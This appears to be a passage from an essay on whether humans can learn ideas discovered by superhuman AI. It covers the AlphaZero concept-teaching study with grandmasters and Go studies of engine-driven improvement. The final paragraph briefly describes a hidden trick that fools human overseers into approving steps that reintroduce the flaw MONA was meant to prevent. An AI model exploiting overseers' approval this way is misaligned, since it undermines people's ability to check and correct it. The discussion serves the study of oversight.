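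v · z(preferred line, t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, t)

at every move t, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Many directions can satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. To find difficult ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

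Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar. To filter them, the researchers first tried to teach the idea behind each direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the idea applied. That version trained on some of these positions and had to do better on others. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, this test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second test kept an idea only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction more accurately than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived.

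In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats White's queen to the first rank and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They first tried to find the best moves in positions based on the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and finally tried new positions. Nobody explained the ideas in words. All four agreed with AlphaZero's choices more often after the lesson than before, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

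Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve by chance one time in sixteen. The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also tested only ideas that had already passed a teachability test. Many of the rejected candidates were probably never ideas at all, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

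Go provides evidence from far more players. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players improving the most. In a second study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that Korean players who had no access to such an engine during military service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. A general change in the game is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

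In a larger study published in 2023, Shin and colleagues used an engine to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the moves became better and more novel after superhuman engines arrived. *Computers and chess masters* reports that novelty was also associated with better moves in this period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the study as evidence that opening innovation increased markedly between 2018 and 2021.

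A player who memorises an engine's openings will score well when an engine is the judge, and a move can be new to human play because an engine suggested it to the player. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that people's moves have matched engines' choices much more often since 2017, so some of the improvement may be copying. Copying could be enough for grading, since a professional who had only memorised the early 3-3 invasion would no longer mark it down.

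Go players and chess grandmasters had good reason to learn from engines because the engines kept winning. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of people adopting strategies that machines discovered. People overseeing a loan system or a business adviser, by contrast, would have to learn from results that might be misleading. If a hidden trick made earlier plans look successful, they could learn to approve the steps that set it up, and their approval would gradually reintroduce the flaw that MONA was meant to prevent.
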